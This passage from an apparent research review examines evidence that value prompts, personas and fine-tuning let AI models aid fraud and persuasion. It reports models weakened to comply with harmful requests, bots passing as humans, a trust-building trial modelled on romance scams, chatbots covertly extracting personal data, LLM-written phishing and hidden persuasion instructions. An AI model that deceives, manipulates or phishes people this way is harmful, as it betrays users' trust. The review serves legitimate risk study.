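In the first tests, the models completed unfinished sentences. The untuned model produced at least one toxic ending in ten tries for 17.0% of the openings, compared with 17.7% with the value prompt and 30.9% after value fine-tuning. On sentences about groups that often face prejudice, the share of negative completions rose from 7.6% to 16.3% with the prompt and 18.5% with fine-tuning. However, this share also reached 22.4% in a version that Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned to summarise chats, so fine-tuning on something other than values can have the same effect. Model size may matter too. In the much larger Gemma 3 27B, the prompt raised negative completions from 16.8% to 23.8%, while fine-tuning raised them only to 18.0%.

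The next tests used about a thousand harmful instructions in 25 categories, with GPT-4o judging the responses. A regression across the 154 models estimated how strongly each value went with each kind of harm. These are the associations that Choi and colleagues discuss:

| Value | Harms that increased with it | Harms that decreased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
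| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Security | | Personal financial advice |

Some of these results match findings about people, such as the association of hedonism with delinquency and rejection of legal norms. The deception results are the most relevant to fraud. Perhaps unexpectedly, models that valued everyone's welfare helped with deception more, and power-seeking models helped less. Choi and colleagues suggest that a universalist model may go along with a deception that seems to serve the common good, but they concede that the link is hard to explain. For the power-seeking models,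 they point out that the training arguments about power often call for preventing violence.

Any single entry in the table is weak evidence. If wording in one debate dataset can make power-seeking models less violent, the table's results partly reflect that dataset. Ten values and 25 categories also give 250 combinations, and about a dozen would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance alone.

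The increases are also relative to other value-tuned models. For the three strongest positive links, Choi and colleagues compared the models tuned to the relevant value with the untuned Llama-2, on a scale from 1 (refuses) to 5 (fully complies). The tuned models scored lower in all three cases. The universalist models averaged 3.43 on deception, compared with 3.51 for the untuned model, and 3.50 on political campaigning, compared with 3.94. The self-direction models averaged 4.10 on sexual content, compared with 4.31. The untuned model was already very compliant, so tuning could not make it much less safe. An experiment starting with a model that normally refuses would be more informative.

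Telling the universalist models to disregard the value in question lowered their deception score to 2.69, compared with 2.91 for a general instruction to be safe. The reductions were smaller in three newer models without value tuning, and the general instruction usually worked better in those models. Both instructions depend on the person who writes the prompt wanting a safer model, which an operator does not.

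In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) started with eight versions of three open models, from raw text predictors to finished chatbots, including some that refuse harmful requests. They defined values more loosely than Schwartz, counting any quality that a reply can express, and chose 15, including empathy, honesty, humour, privacy, creativity, deception and violence. From existing collections of paired replies, they picked the pairs in which only one reply expressed a given value and trained the model to prefer that reply. They also tried prompting for the value instead.

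In the finished chatbots, prompting had a much larger effect than training. Mistral's chatbot expressed a given target value in 2.8% of its replies by default, averaged over the 15 values. Training alone raised this to 4.5%, a prompt alone to 42.9%, and the two together to 48.8%. The raw text predictors hardly responded to prompts. This fits the other evidence that an operator with a modern chatbot gains little from fine-tuning it.

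Arora and colleagues then gave the trained and prompted models 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. Models steered toward empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the original models, while those steered toward deception or violence refused less often. Inverting a value therefore seems to make a model less safe, roughly as Yehudai and colleagues feared. But creativity reduced refusals more than deception or violence did, possibly because creative replies tend to engage fully with the user's request. A safety filter that checked prompts only for sinister values would therefore miss creativity, the value that reduced refusals most in this experiment.

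Personality prompts can have similar effects. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted models including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B with self-descriptions that set the Big Five traits high, low or in between. Descriptions of low conscientiousness cut scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell substantially, so the models may partly have been imitating someone who answers carelessly.

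When prompted with a combination of traits meant to resemble the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism, GPT-4.1 lost 26.4 points and Llama-3-70B lost 22.0 on questions about everyday morality, but each lost less than 3 on general knowledge. Fitz and colleagues conclude that a prompt can compromise a model's ethics and leave its abilities intact. This is a little puzzling because the combination included low conscientiousness, which on its own had lowered general knowledge scores.

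These were multiple-choice tests. A model that picks the callous answer after being asked to be callous is following its prompt. The scores show that it can recognise what a callous person would choose, which would be useful to a manipulator, but they don't measure whether it would manipulate anyone or do it well.

### Playing villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well models play bad people. They took 800 characters from 325 fictional scenes, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels. They gave each model a character profile and the situation, and had it continue the scene.

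| Level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, who set out to do harm | 2.62 |

The scores measure persona fidelity, which is how closely a model's output matches the character it was told to play. A language model read each scene, listed everything the character said or did that didn't fit the profile, and gave each fault a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

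$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the severity of the worst fault, and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that longer dialogues offer more chances to slip. Suppose a character speaks four times and has two faults, with severities of 3 and 2. The score is then 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 2.8.

Under the formula, one extra fault of the lowest severity lowers the score by at least 0.5 points. If the dialogues are equally long, the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains therefore equals about one additional minor fault per character. The gap is consistent, and it persisted when Yi and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt or let the models reason before answering, but it hardly means that models can't play villains.

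Nearly three quarters of the decline happens between flawed but good characters and egoists. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards models for being honest and helpful and so might make selfishness hard to imitate. Scarcity in fiction doesn't explain the drop well, because egoists make up 27.5% of the characters in the full collection from which the researchers drew their test, more than paragons do, although villains make up only 2.6%.

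Other results fit the safety explanation less well. Among villains, the judging model took off the most points for characters described as hypocritical, deceitful or selfish, with average penalties of 3.52 to 3.55. But the average penalty was slightly higher for loyal paragons (3.43) than for manipulative villains (3.39), even though developers don't train models to avoid loyalty. The ranking of models is also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.1, from a family known for strict safety training, scored only 2.48 on villains despite being near the top of a popular chatbot ranking. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which Yi and colleagues don't single out for strictness, scored even lower.

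These results all depend on language models' judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, also assigned the moral levels and personality traits. Judging whether a line is out of character is harder for a schemer than for a saint, because a schemer might have a reason for almost anything. Some of the faults the judge marked could be moves that a human reader would find clever.

Yi and colleagues discuss an example that is more persuasive than the averages. Two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel meet, each hoping to outwit the other. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning had the rulers insult and threaten each other, and one gave away valuable information for nothing. The researchers say models commonly fail by replacing manipulation with shallow aggression.

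Choosing misconduct for a character is also different from portraying it convincingly. In the frozen stories described earlier, most models usually followed a persona into misconduct. But a model may readily have its character lie and still write an unconvincing lie.

The models in this test all date from 2025, and models that write better may well play villains better. However, Yi and colleagues found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it played villains, so progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee improvement on this one.

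### Arguing for harmful ends

Without giving a model a villainous persona, an operator can also simply tell it to win someone over to a harmful belief or act. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models would try. The model under test had to persuade a simulated user, played by a second model, who disagreed with a given statement. A third model judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements fell into six categories, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The researchers counted attempts instead of successes because it would be unethical to test such arguments on real people.

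GPT-4o argued in favour of the crime in 59 of 100 cases, but refused every time when users asked it for direct help with the same crimes. Its safety training evidently covered helping to commit a crime much better than persuading someone else to commit one. Several other models, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, refused to argue for nearly all the crimes. Fine-tuning designed to weaken GPT-4o's safeguards removed almost all its refusals. These rates are approximate, because the judging model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 84% of a sample chosen to include difficult cases, and on 77% of the cases in it about crimes. The models tried to persuade less often over ten rounds, as the conversations drifted off topic or the models began to flatter the user.

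Developers have since improved some models. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), the same team reported that it had alerted Google and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme acts.

A follow-up study by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever argued for serious crimes. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning made no such difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. The three newer models date from late 2025, and results changed so much between Gemini versions that they can't be assumed to hold for later models.

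Conspiracy theories matter more for disinformation than serious crimes do, and even the cautious models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused to argue for conspiracy theories, or for weakening human control of AI, only 15 to 20% of the time. Open models may refuse less often. In a five-week student project in early 2026, Begmuratov put 100 conspiracy claims to four open models, which argued for the claims in 85 to 100% of cases.

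None of these tests gave the persuading model a value prompt. A plain instruction was enough to get arguments for a false claim, so an operator doesn't need an inverted value for that. A value prompt might still make the arguments sound as if they came from a particular kind of person.

### Hostile characters and kind ones

The harmful opinions that Shen and colleagues found and the poorly portrayed villains that Yi and colleagues found could both come from a tendency to make every antagonist openly hostile. A model with that tendency will score high for harm in a political argument and low for fidelity in a scene that requires cunning. Someone running an account that expresses contempt for one side of a debate loses little from the lack of subtlety, so the evidence that the method can be inverted for that purpose is fairly good.

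Deception seems harder to bring out. Even after training and prompting, Arora and colleagues' models expressed deception in under 10% of their replies, compared with about 70% for empathy. The chatbots that were supposed to be deceptive most often expressed transparency and accountability. The design of the experiment may partly explain this. The training set for deception had 1,780 examples, while the one for empathy had 66,509. The replies were essays, poems and similar pieces on political issues, which offer few opportunities to deceive. A model that labels the values in a text would also probably miss successful deception.

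The caring friend, whose displayed values are kind, is a much easier persona for a model to play. On Yi and colleagues' scale it would count as a moral paragon, the type of character that models play best. It also benefits from a side effect that Arora and colleagues found. Models given any of the 15 values they tested, including deception and violence, used more empathetic language and did more to validate what the user felt or thought. The researchers present this as a risk to ordinary users, who may become dependent or overconfident, but it also closely resembles the work of staff who build trust with victims in romance scams.

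The values themselves may not have caused this warmth. Arora and colleagues took their examples from collections in which empathy is among the most common qualities, so training on almost any part of them might have made a model warmer. Training a version on a random selection from the same collections would help settle the question. The cause matters little to an operator, who gets a warmer model either way.

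A model's difficulty with deceit would matter more if it had to run the whole fraud, staying affectionate for weeks while steering the victim towards a payment. That would take patience and concealment, which the two fantasy rulers lacked when Claude played them. None of these experiments tested whether a model could run a fraud from start to finish.

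## Trials with people: trust, personal information and fraud

No ethics board would approve a real fraud as an experiment, so trials with people test parts of one. Researchers have measured whether a model can pass as a person, win a stranger's trust, draw out personal information, or get someone to click on a link, but they have not yet combined these steps in a single trial.

### Passing as a person

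In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested the same models with and without a persona. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick the person. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers, who took turns as the judge and the person being judged. Judges chatted with both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. A judge who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

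Both versions of the prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona version also told it to play a shy young person who is familiar with internet culture, writes casually and doesn't know everything. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human across 1,023 games.

| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
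|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |

The persona doubled the rate at which judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person, to nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen had picked the best of five prompts they tried in an earlier online study, so an arbitrary persona would probably do worse.

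Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The most common reasons for a verdict were the partner's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%), and many judges cited only a gut feeling. Style and flow are largely what the persona prompt changed. The prompt contained nothing about values, and a typical game had eight messages, too few to learn much about what someone cares about.

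The prompt changed personality and writing style together, so the trial can't show which mattered more. Jones and Bergen argue that style can't explain everything, because the model had to seem more human than a real person. This argument is not quite decisive, because a person who writes stiffly could lose to the model on style alone.

The judges all knew that one partner was a machine, so the trial involved little deception. This knowledge also made them more alert than most victims of fraud would be. Other tests have given similar results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a persona-prompted bot. When the partner was a bot, players identified it only 60% of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in only 17 of 36 games, although the researchers had expected the Finnish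 language and culture to expose the model.

Imitating a particular person is harder. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers often preferred a model's imitation to the real person's replies, whereas acquaintances picked the real replies most often. The study had only five strangers and seven acquaintances, so this is only weak evidence that the caring friend, who starts out as a stranger, would deceive people more easily than someone posing as a relative.

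### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues interviewed scam workers and also tested whether a model could do the workers' job of building trust. Twenty-two people, mostly from a university community, completed what they believed was a study of how relationships form online. For seven days, they texted with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added software for memory and more human-like timing. Both followed a plan based on scammers' methods but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

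Participants trusted the model more than the person on the average of three questionnaires (p = 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and was not significant for reliability (p = 0.076). The model also got more people to install its app (46% compared with 18%).

The app result is weaker than it looks, because only about ten people installed the model's app and four installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but an exact test for paired answers passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, so some participants may simply have wanted one app more than the other.

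The most likely reason participants trusted the model more is the attention it gave them. They described it as a good listener and constantly pleasant, and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. The human partners received far fewer, even though they chatted as part of their regular work duties so that other tasks would not compete for their time. Warmth, patience and quantity of contact varied together, so any of them could explain the result. Professional scammers, who have months of practice and face punishment for missing quotas, might also have done better than these briefly trained partners.

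The meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) found no significant average difference in trust or rapport between artificial and human partners. It found strong evidence that people behave with equal trust towards both, but the evidence on how much trust they feel was ambiguous. A scam operation could still benefit from using a model that people trusted only as much as its human staff, if the model were cheaper.

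The model's mistakes did little damage. It forgot one participant's name and introduced itself to someone a second time, but people accepted ordinary excuses about being forgetful. A few suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise. Gressel and colleagues argue that a believable persona needs small contradictions, because models tend to be too consistent. They didn't test this, and forgetting a name is different from abandoning a principle, but their argument conflicts with the assumption that more coherence always makes a persona more convincing.

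To meet the ethics board's conditions for the deception, the researchers screened participants for distress, banned links and media, reviewed the chats twice a day, and told participants the truth at the end, offering to delete their data. They recorded no harm. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest, so those who remained may have enjoyed the conversations more than most people would. Because participants were asked to chat, and only for a week, the trial also gives little evidence of how many strangers would answer a first message, or hand over money months later.

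### Drawing out personal information

A larger trial came closer to isolating the effect of warmth. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each of 502 people recruited online to one of twelve chatbots, each of which combined one of three open models with one of four strategies. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, but not that it might be trying to collect their data.

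The benign chatbot had no instruction to ask for personal information. The direct one asked for it openly, and the useful one answered the person's question before asking. The reciprocal one did the same as the useful one and also offered empathy, reassurance and stories about other people's experiences. The three chatbots that sought personal information asked for it about equally often, so comparing the useful and reciprocal versions nearly isolates the effect of warmth.

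| Strategy | Personal information obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Share of 40 confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least | Low | 7.5% |
| Direct | Most, level with useful | High | 40% |
| Useful | Most, level with direct | High | 42.5% |
| Reciprocal | Between benign and the other two | Lower than direct and useful | 10% |

Warmth reduced the amount of information people gave, but made them less suspicious and more truthful. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one. But the difference in trust between the reciprocal and useful versions was not significant, so the benefit of warmth is clearer in perceived risk and honesty than in trust.

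Judging by the reported test statistic, strategy accounts for about 44% of the variation in how participants ranked by the amount they disclosed, while the choice of model accounts for about 3%. Much of the 44% must come from the benign chatbot rarely asking for personal information. Llama 3 70B obtained more information than the two smaller models, partly because it asked several questions in quick succession, which annoyed some people.

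Zhan and colleagues also tried a written form that asked people for data in exchange for a more personal chat. Only 24% of people given the form disclosed anything, compared with over 90% of those who talked to the data-seeking chatbots. Conversation itself seems to make people more willing to disclose information, even when the chatbot isn't very charming.

The researchers checked whether participants had lied by comparing some of their answers with the recruitment site's demographic records. Of the 61 participants they could check, 57 had been honest in the later survey about whether they had given false data. This makes the finding about truthfulness more credible than one based on self-reports alone.

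An ethics board approved the trial. The researchers ran the models on university computers, told participants the full purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data. They decided not to publish the conversations, because participants would still have been recognisable with their names removed.

The reciprocal chatbot resembles a benevolent persona because it was helpful, kind and forgiving. A value prompt for benevolence might produce similar behaviour. But the trial compared ways of asking for personal information, and each conversation lasted one session. Its results support using a kind manner, but do not show whether the kindness has to fit with the persona's other priorities.

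### Fluency and personal details

Phishing messages are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. By 2024, trials had shown that language models could write them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on automated personalised emails. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% in a control group. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared model-written and human-written messages among roughly 9,000 university employees. Neither comparison separated the effect of good writing from the effect of knowledge about the recipient.

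For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. The personalised messages used whatever information a web search for the employee's address found.

| Message | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
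| Personalised by a model | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

Fluent messages written by a model drew no more clicks than an ordinary human template. Personal details clearly increased clicks, but probably by less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues emphasise. Most people who received a generic message had no public information online, while everyone who received a personalised one did, and these groups may differ in how readily they click on any message.

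The researchers also sent each generic message to about 300 people for whom public information was available. Around 7% clicked on the model's version and 5% on the human one. The click rate for personalised messages was about one and a half to two times as high. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of personal details, because the generic messages concerned a survey or a password, while the personalised ones were mostly about academic events and collaborations.

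The human writer had the same information and the same list of invented senders, and spent seven minutes on each recipient. The human writer's emails did much better, which suggests that choosing and using details well matters more than having them. The models also did worst with the people they had the most information about, 6.3% of whom clicked, compared with over 12% of the others. When the models had more material, they paraphrased more and included fewer specifics, although people with large public profiles may also be more careful. All the models were small and ran on the researchers' own equipment, so current models could probably close much of the gap with the human writer.

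The trial was part of the university's compulsory security training, so employees could not opt out and the researchers did not ask for their individual consent. The staff council and data protection officers approved it. Employees received a general warning beforehand, which probably lowered the click rates, and an explanation afterwards. The researchers read every email before sending it and counted clicks anonymously.

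Other researchers avoid the consent problem by asking volunteers to judge messages they know are fake. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written from details the workers supplied. Participants said they would click in 31.9% of cases when the email mentioned only their workplace, and in 43.0% when it included their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. The odds of intending to click were 2.29 times as high with the fuller details (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.43). The two intermediate levels of detail were not clearly more effective than the lowest.

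Participants' explanations suggest why. In 67% of their comments about personal relevance, they said it made a message more convincing. In the other 33%, they said it made the message less convincing, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. Some people also distrusted messages that were too friendly or flattering, so warmth that is effective after a week of conversation can seem suspicious in a stranger's first email.

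The study had ethics approval and participants' consent, and no message reached a real inbox. Participants knew they were reading phishing and only stated what they intended to do, so the figures are useful for comparing levels of detail but not for predicting real click rates.

### The missing test of consistent values

None of these trials varied whether a persona's values fit together. The persona in the Turing test changed age, manner and style, the week-long friend differed in attentiveness from the human it was compared with, and the phishing emails were too short to reveal a set of priorities. The trials therefore do not directly support the warning's third claim, that coherence makes a persona more convincing.

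Related research mostly concerns how similar two parties' values are. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) gave pairs of model-driven characters values from Schwartz's theory and found that those with more similar values tended to trust each other more, but it involved no human participants. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) studied 24 students, but it examined how well a robot's priorities matched theirs. Similarity is different from coherence, since a persona can closely match its target's values and still contradict itself, or have coherent values that the target dislikes.

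Consistency may affect trust. A student interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) said that more consistent answers make the chatbot easier to trust. That comment is about a tool's predictability, however, and people may be more forgiving of inconsistency in a friend.

A direct test would give people conversations that differ only in whether the persona's values are consistent, then measure trust and compliance. But some values are more likeable than others. If the consistent persona were kind and the inconsistent one were sometimes selfish, any difference in trust might only reflect a preference for kindness.

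Pairing four values in different ways would solve this. On Schwartz's circle, benevolence and universalism are neighbours, and they lie opposite achievement and power.

| Condition | One persona | Another persona |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Benevolence and universalism | Achievement and power |
| Inconsistent | Benevolence and achievement | Universalism and power |

Each value appears once in each row, so both conditions contain the same amount of kindness and ambition. If $T$ is the average trust in a persona and the letters stand for its two values, the effect of consistency is

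$$E = \frac{T_{BU} + T_{AP}}{2} - \frac{T_{BA} + T_{UP}}{2}$$

Suppose people rate the kind persona 5 out of 7, the ambitious one 3, and both mixed ones 4. Then $E$ is zero, because kindness has raised trust but consistency has not. A positive $E$ would support the warning, while a negative $E$ would suggest that contradictions make a persona seem more human, as Gressel and colleagues propose.

The inconsistent personas would need to describe similar dilemmas and resolve them in incompatible ways. Mentioning two opposing values would not be enough, since many people care about both their friends and their careers. The consistent and inconsistent personas should be the same in every other respect, including warmth, reply times, message length and knowledge of the participant. The researchers should also measure participants' own values, to separate the effect of a persona's consistency from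 that of its similarity to the participant, and ask participants afterwards whether they noticed the contradictions.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers a partial model for such a trial. Its 263 decision-makers received advice from a person or a language model without knowing which, and the adviser was either always or only sometimes helpful. Roughly the right design would vary the adviser's values instead of its helpfulness and end with a harmless request to measure compliance.

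The trial would need about 375 people in each condition, far more than the 22 in the romance study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 46% to 36%. It should also last several days, because people have little chance to notice a stranger's values in an exchange of eight messages.

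## Trials with people: changing opinions

Trials of persuasion tend to be much larger than trials of fraud, because volunteers can easily consent to hearing an argument about politics. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read a message or chat with a model, and then rate their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the average shift in percentage points, compared with a control group that received no such argument. The largest trials can detect differences of half a point, so they are well suited to testing whether a persona adds to the effect of a plain argument.

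### The reader, the speaker and the argument

People who say that values make a message persuasive may mean the reader's values, the values the speaker displays, or the content of the argument. Suppose an operator wants a reader who cares about tradition and security to support a carbon tax. The operator could rewrite the argument to appeal to protecting the homeland instead of fairness to poor countries, which psychologists call moral reframing. Or the operator could keep the argument and have a churchgoing grandfather present it, hoping that readers trust people like themselves.

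Both methods match something to the reader, but the warning's claim about coherence is that the grandfather is more convincing when everything he says fits one set of priorities.

*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) reports a link between successful persuasion in online discussions and similarity in the values participants expressed. Shared values may not be the cause, since people with similar values may also start out closer to agreement or treat each other more politely. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that deliberately varies the speaker or the argument.

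### Speaking as a partisan

Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford has led several of the main experiments, including the one that comes closest to testing a persona. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages for and against three statements, about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote some messages using the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican, without naming a party, and others without taking on a role. Each of 4,955 Americans read one message on each issue, written by either GPT-4 or a political consultant.

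Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were 1.7 points more persuasive than messages in the other party's voice when arguing for a statement, and 0.6 points more when arguing against one. Compared with GPT-4's messages without a role, they were 1.2 points more persuasive when arguing for a statement and 1.3 points less when arguing against one. None of these four differences was statistically significant. In two of the six individual cases, however, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were clearly more persuasive than those in the other party's voice, by 4.3 points when arguing that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points when arguing against vaccine mandates.

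This null result is useful, but it may be due more to how GPT-4 played the roles than to personas themselves. Readers correctly identified the partisanship of the role-playing model only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what partisans believe, or produced stereotypes that put readers off. The second explanation fits the exaggerated values that Song and colleagues found in demographic personas. The role changed the argument as well as the speaker, so even a positive result would not have isolated the speaker's effect.

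### What moves opinions in a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested many possible influences together in a much larger trial. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models, from tiny open ones to GPT-4.5. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

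| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training by its developer | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's first training | 1.59 |
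| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The researchers personalised the conversations by putting the participant's initial opinion and written reasons into the prompt, by fine-tuning models on conversations that came with such information plus nine demographic and political facts, or by using this information to select the best reply. No method added more than a point in any of the experiments. None of the information directly measured values, so 0.43 points is not an estimate of what value matching would add.

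A comparison of eight instructions for how to persuade gives more direct evidence. Telling the model to use moral reframing did significantly worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could, as did telling it to use deep canvassing, a technique that campaigners use in long doorstep conversations. Telling it to use facts did best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction.

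The number of checkable factual claims explains much of this pattern. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation among all conditions. Moral reframing may therefore have failed partly because it left less room for facts. A reframed argument with as many facts as the plain one might do better, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

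Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. It was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older version, though more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, not a reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one large open model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and it became no more persuasive. This is only slightly reassuring, because someone spreading disinformation wants people to believe a particular falsehood, and a model could present it alongside mostly accurate claims.

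Smaller studies of matched messages give mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, reviews several of them. Simchon and colleagues found that people judged political advertisements more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. El Baff and colleagues had a model rewrite weak arguments to suit liberal or conservative worldviews, and the new versions received better ratings. But Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's targeted messages were not necessarily more effective than good generic ones. People can also rate a text as persuasive without changing their minds, and rewriting a weak argument might improve it for any reader. The strongest positive result comes from live debates by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human opponents when it had no personal information, and more persuasive when it did.

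### Models against debating champions

If facts matter this much, a model should do well against people who argue for a living, even without a persona. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants discussed ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person. Among the human persuaders, ordinary online workers could earn £10, and the others competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

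| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the number of claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models were only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Participants also rated the slower version 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale.

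A persona that has to pass as a person in a live chat would therefore lose much of the model's advantage. It would lose less on a forum, where people expect long posts and can't see how long each one took to write. Even the slowed model matched trained experts, whom most operators could not afford to hire in large numbers.

Human persuaders also reported how they had tried to convince people. Conversations in which they relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those in which they relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than the larger study, which assigned instructions at random, but the two results are consistent.

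The models' advantage extended to a small real decision. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. This is a much smaller decision than sending savings to a stranger, but it shows that the effect isn't limited to survey answers.

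Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the canvassers nor the model had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

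Participants in those trials had agreed to talk about politics, which people seldom do with a chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service to study persuasion in everyday use. They recruited registered voters from three American states, let them get used to the service for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

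For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

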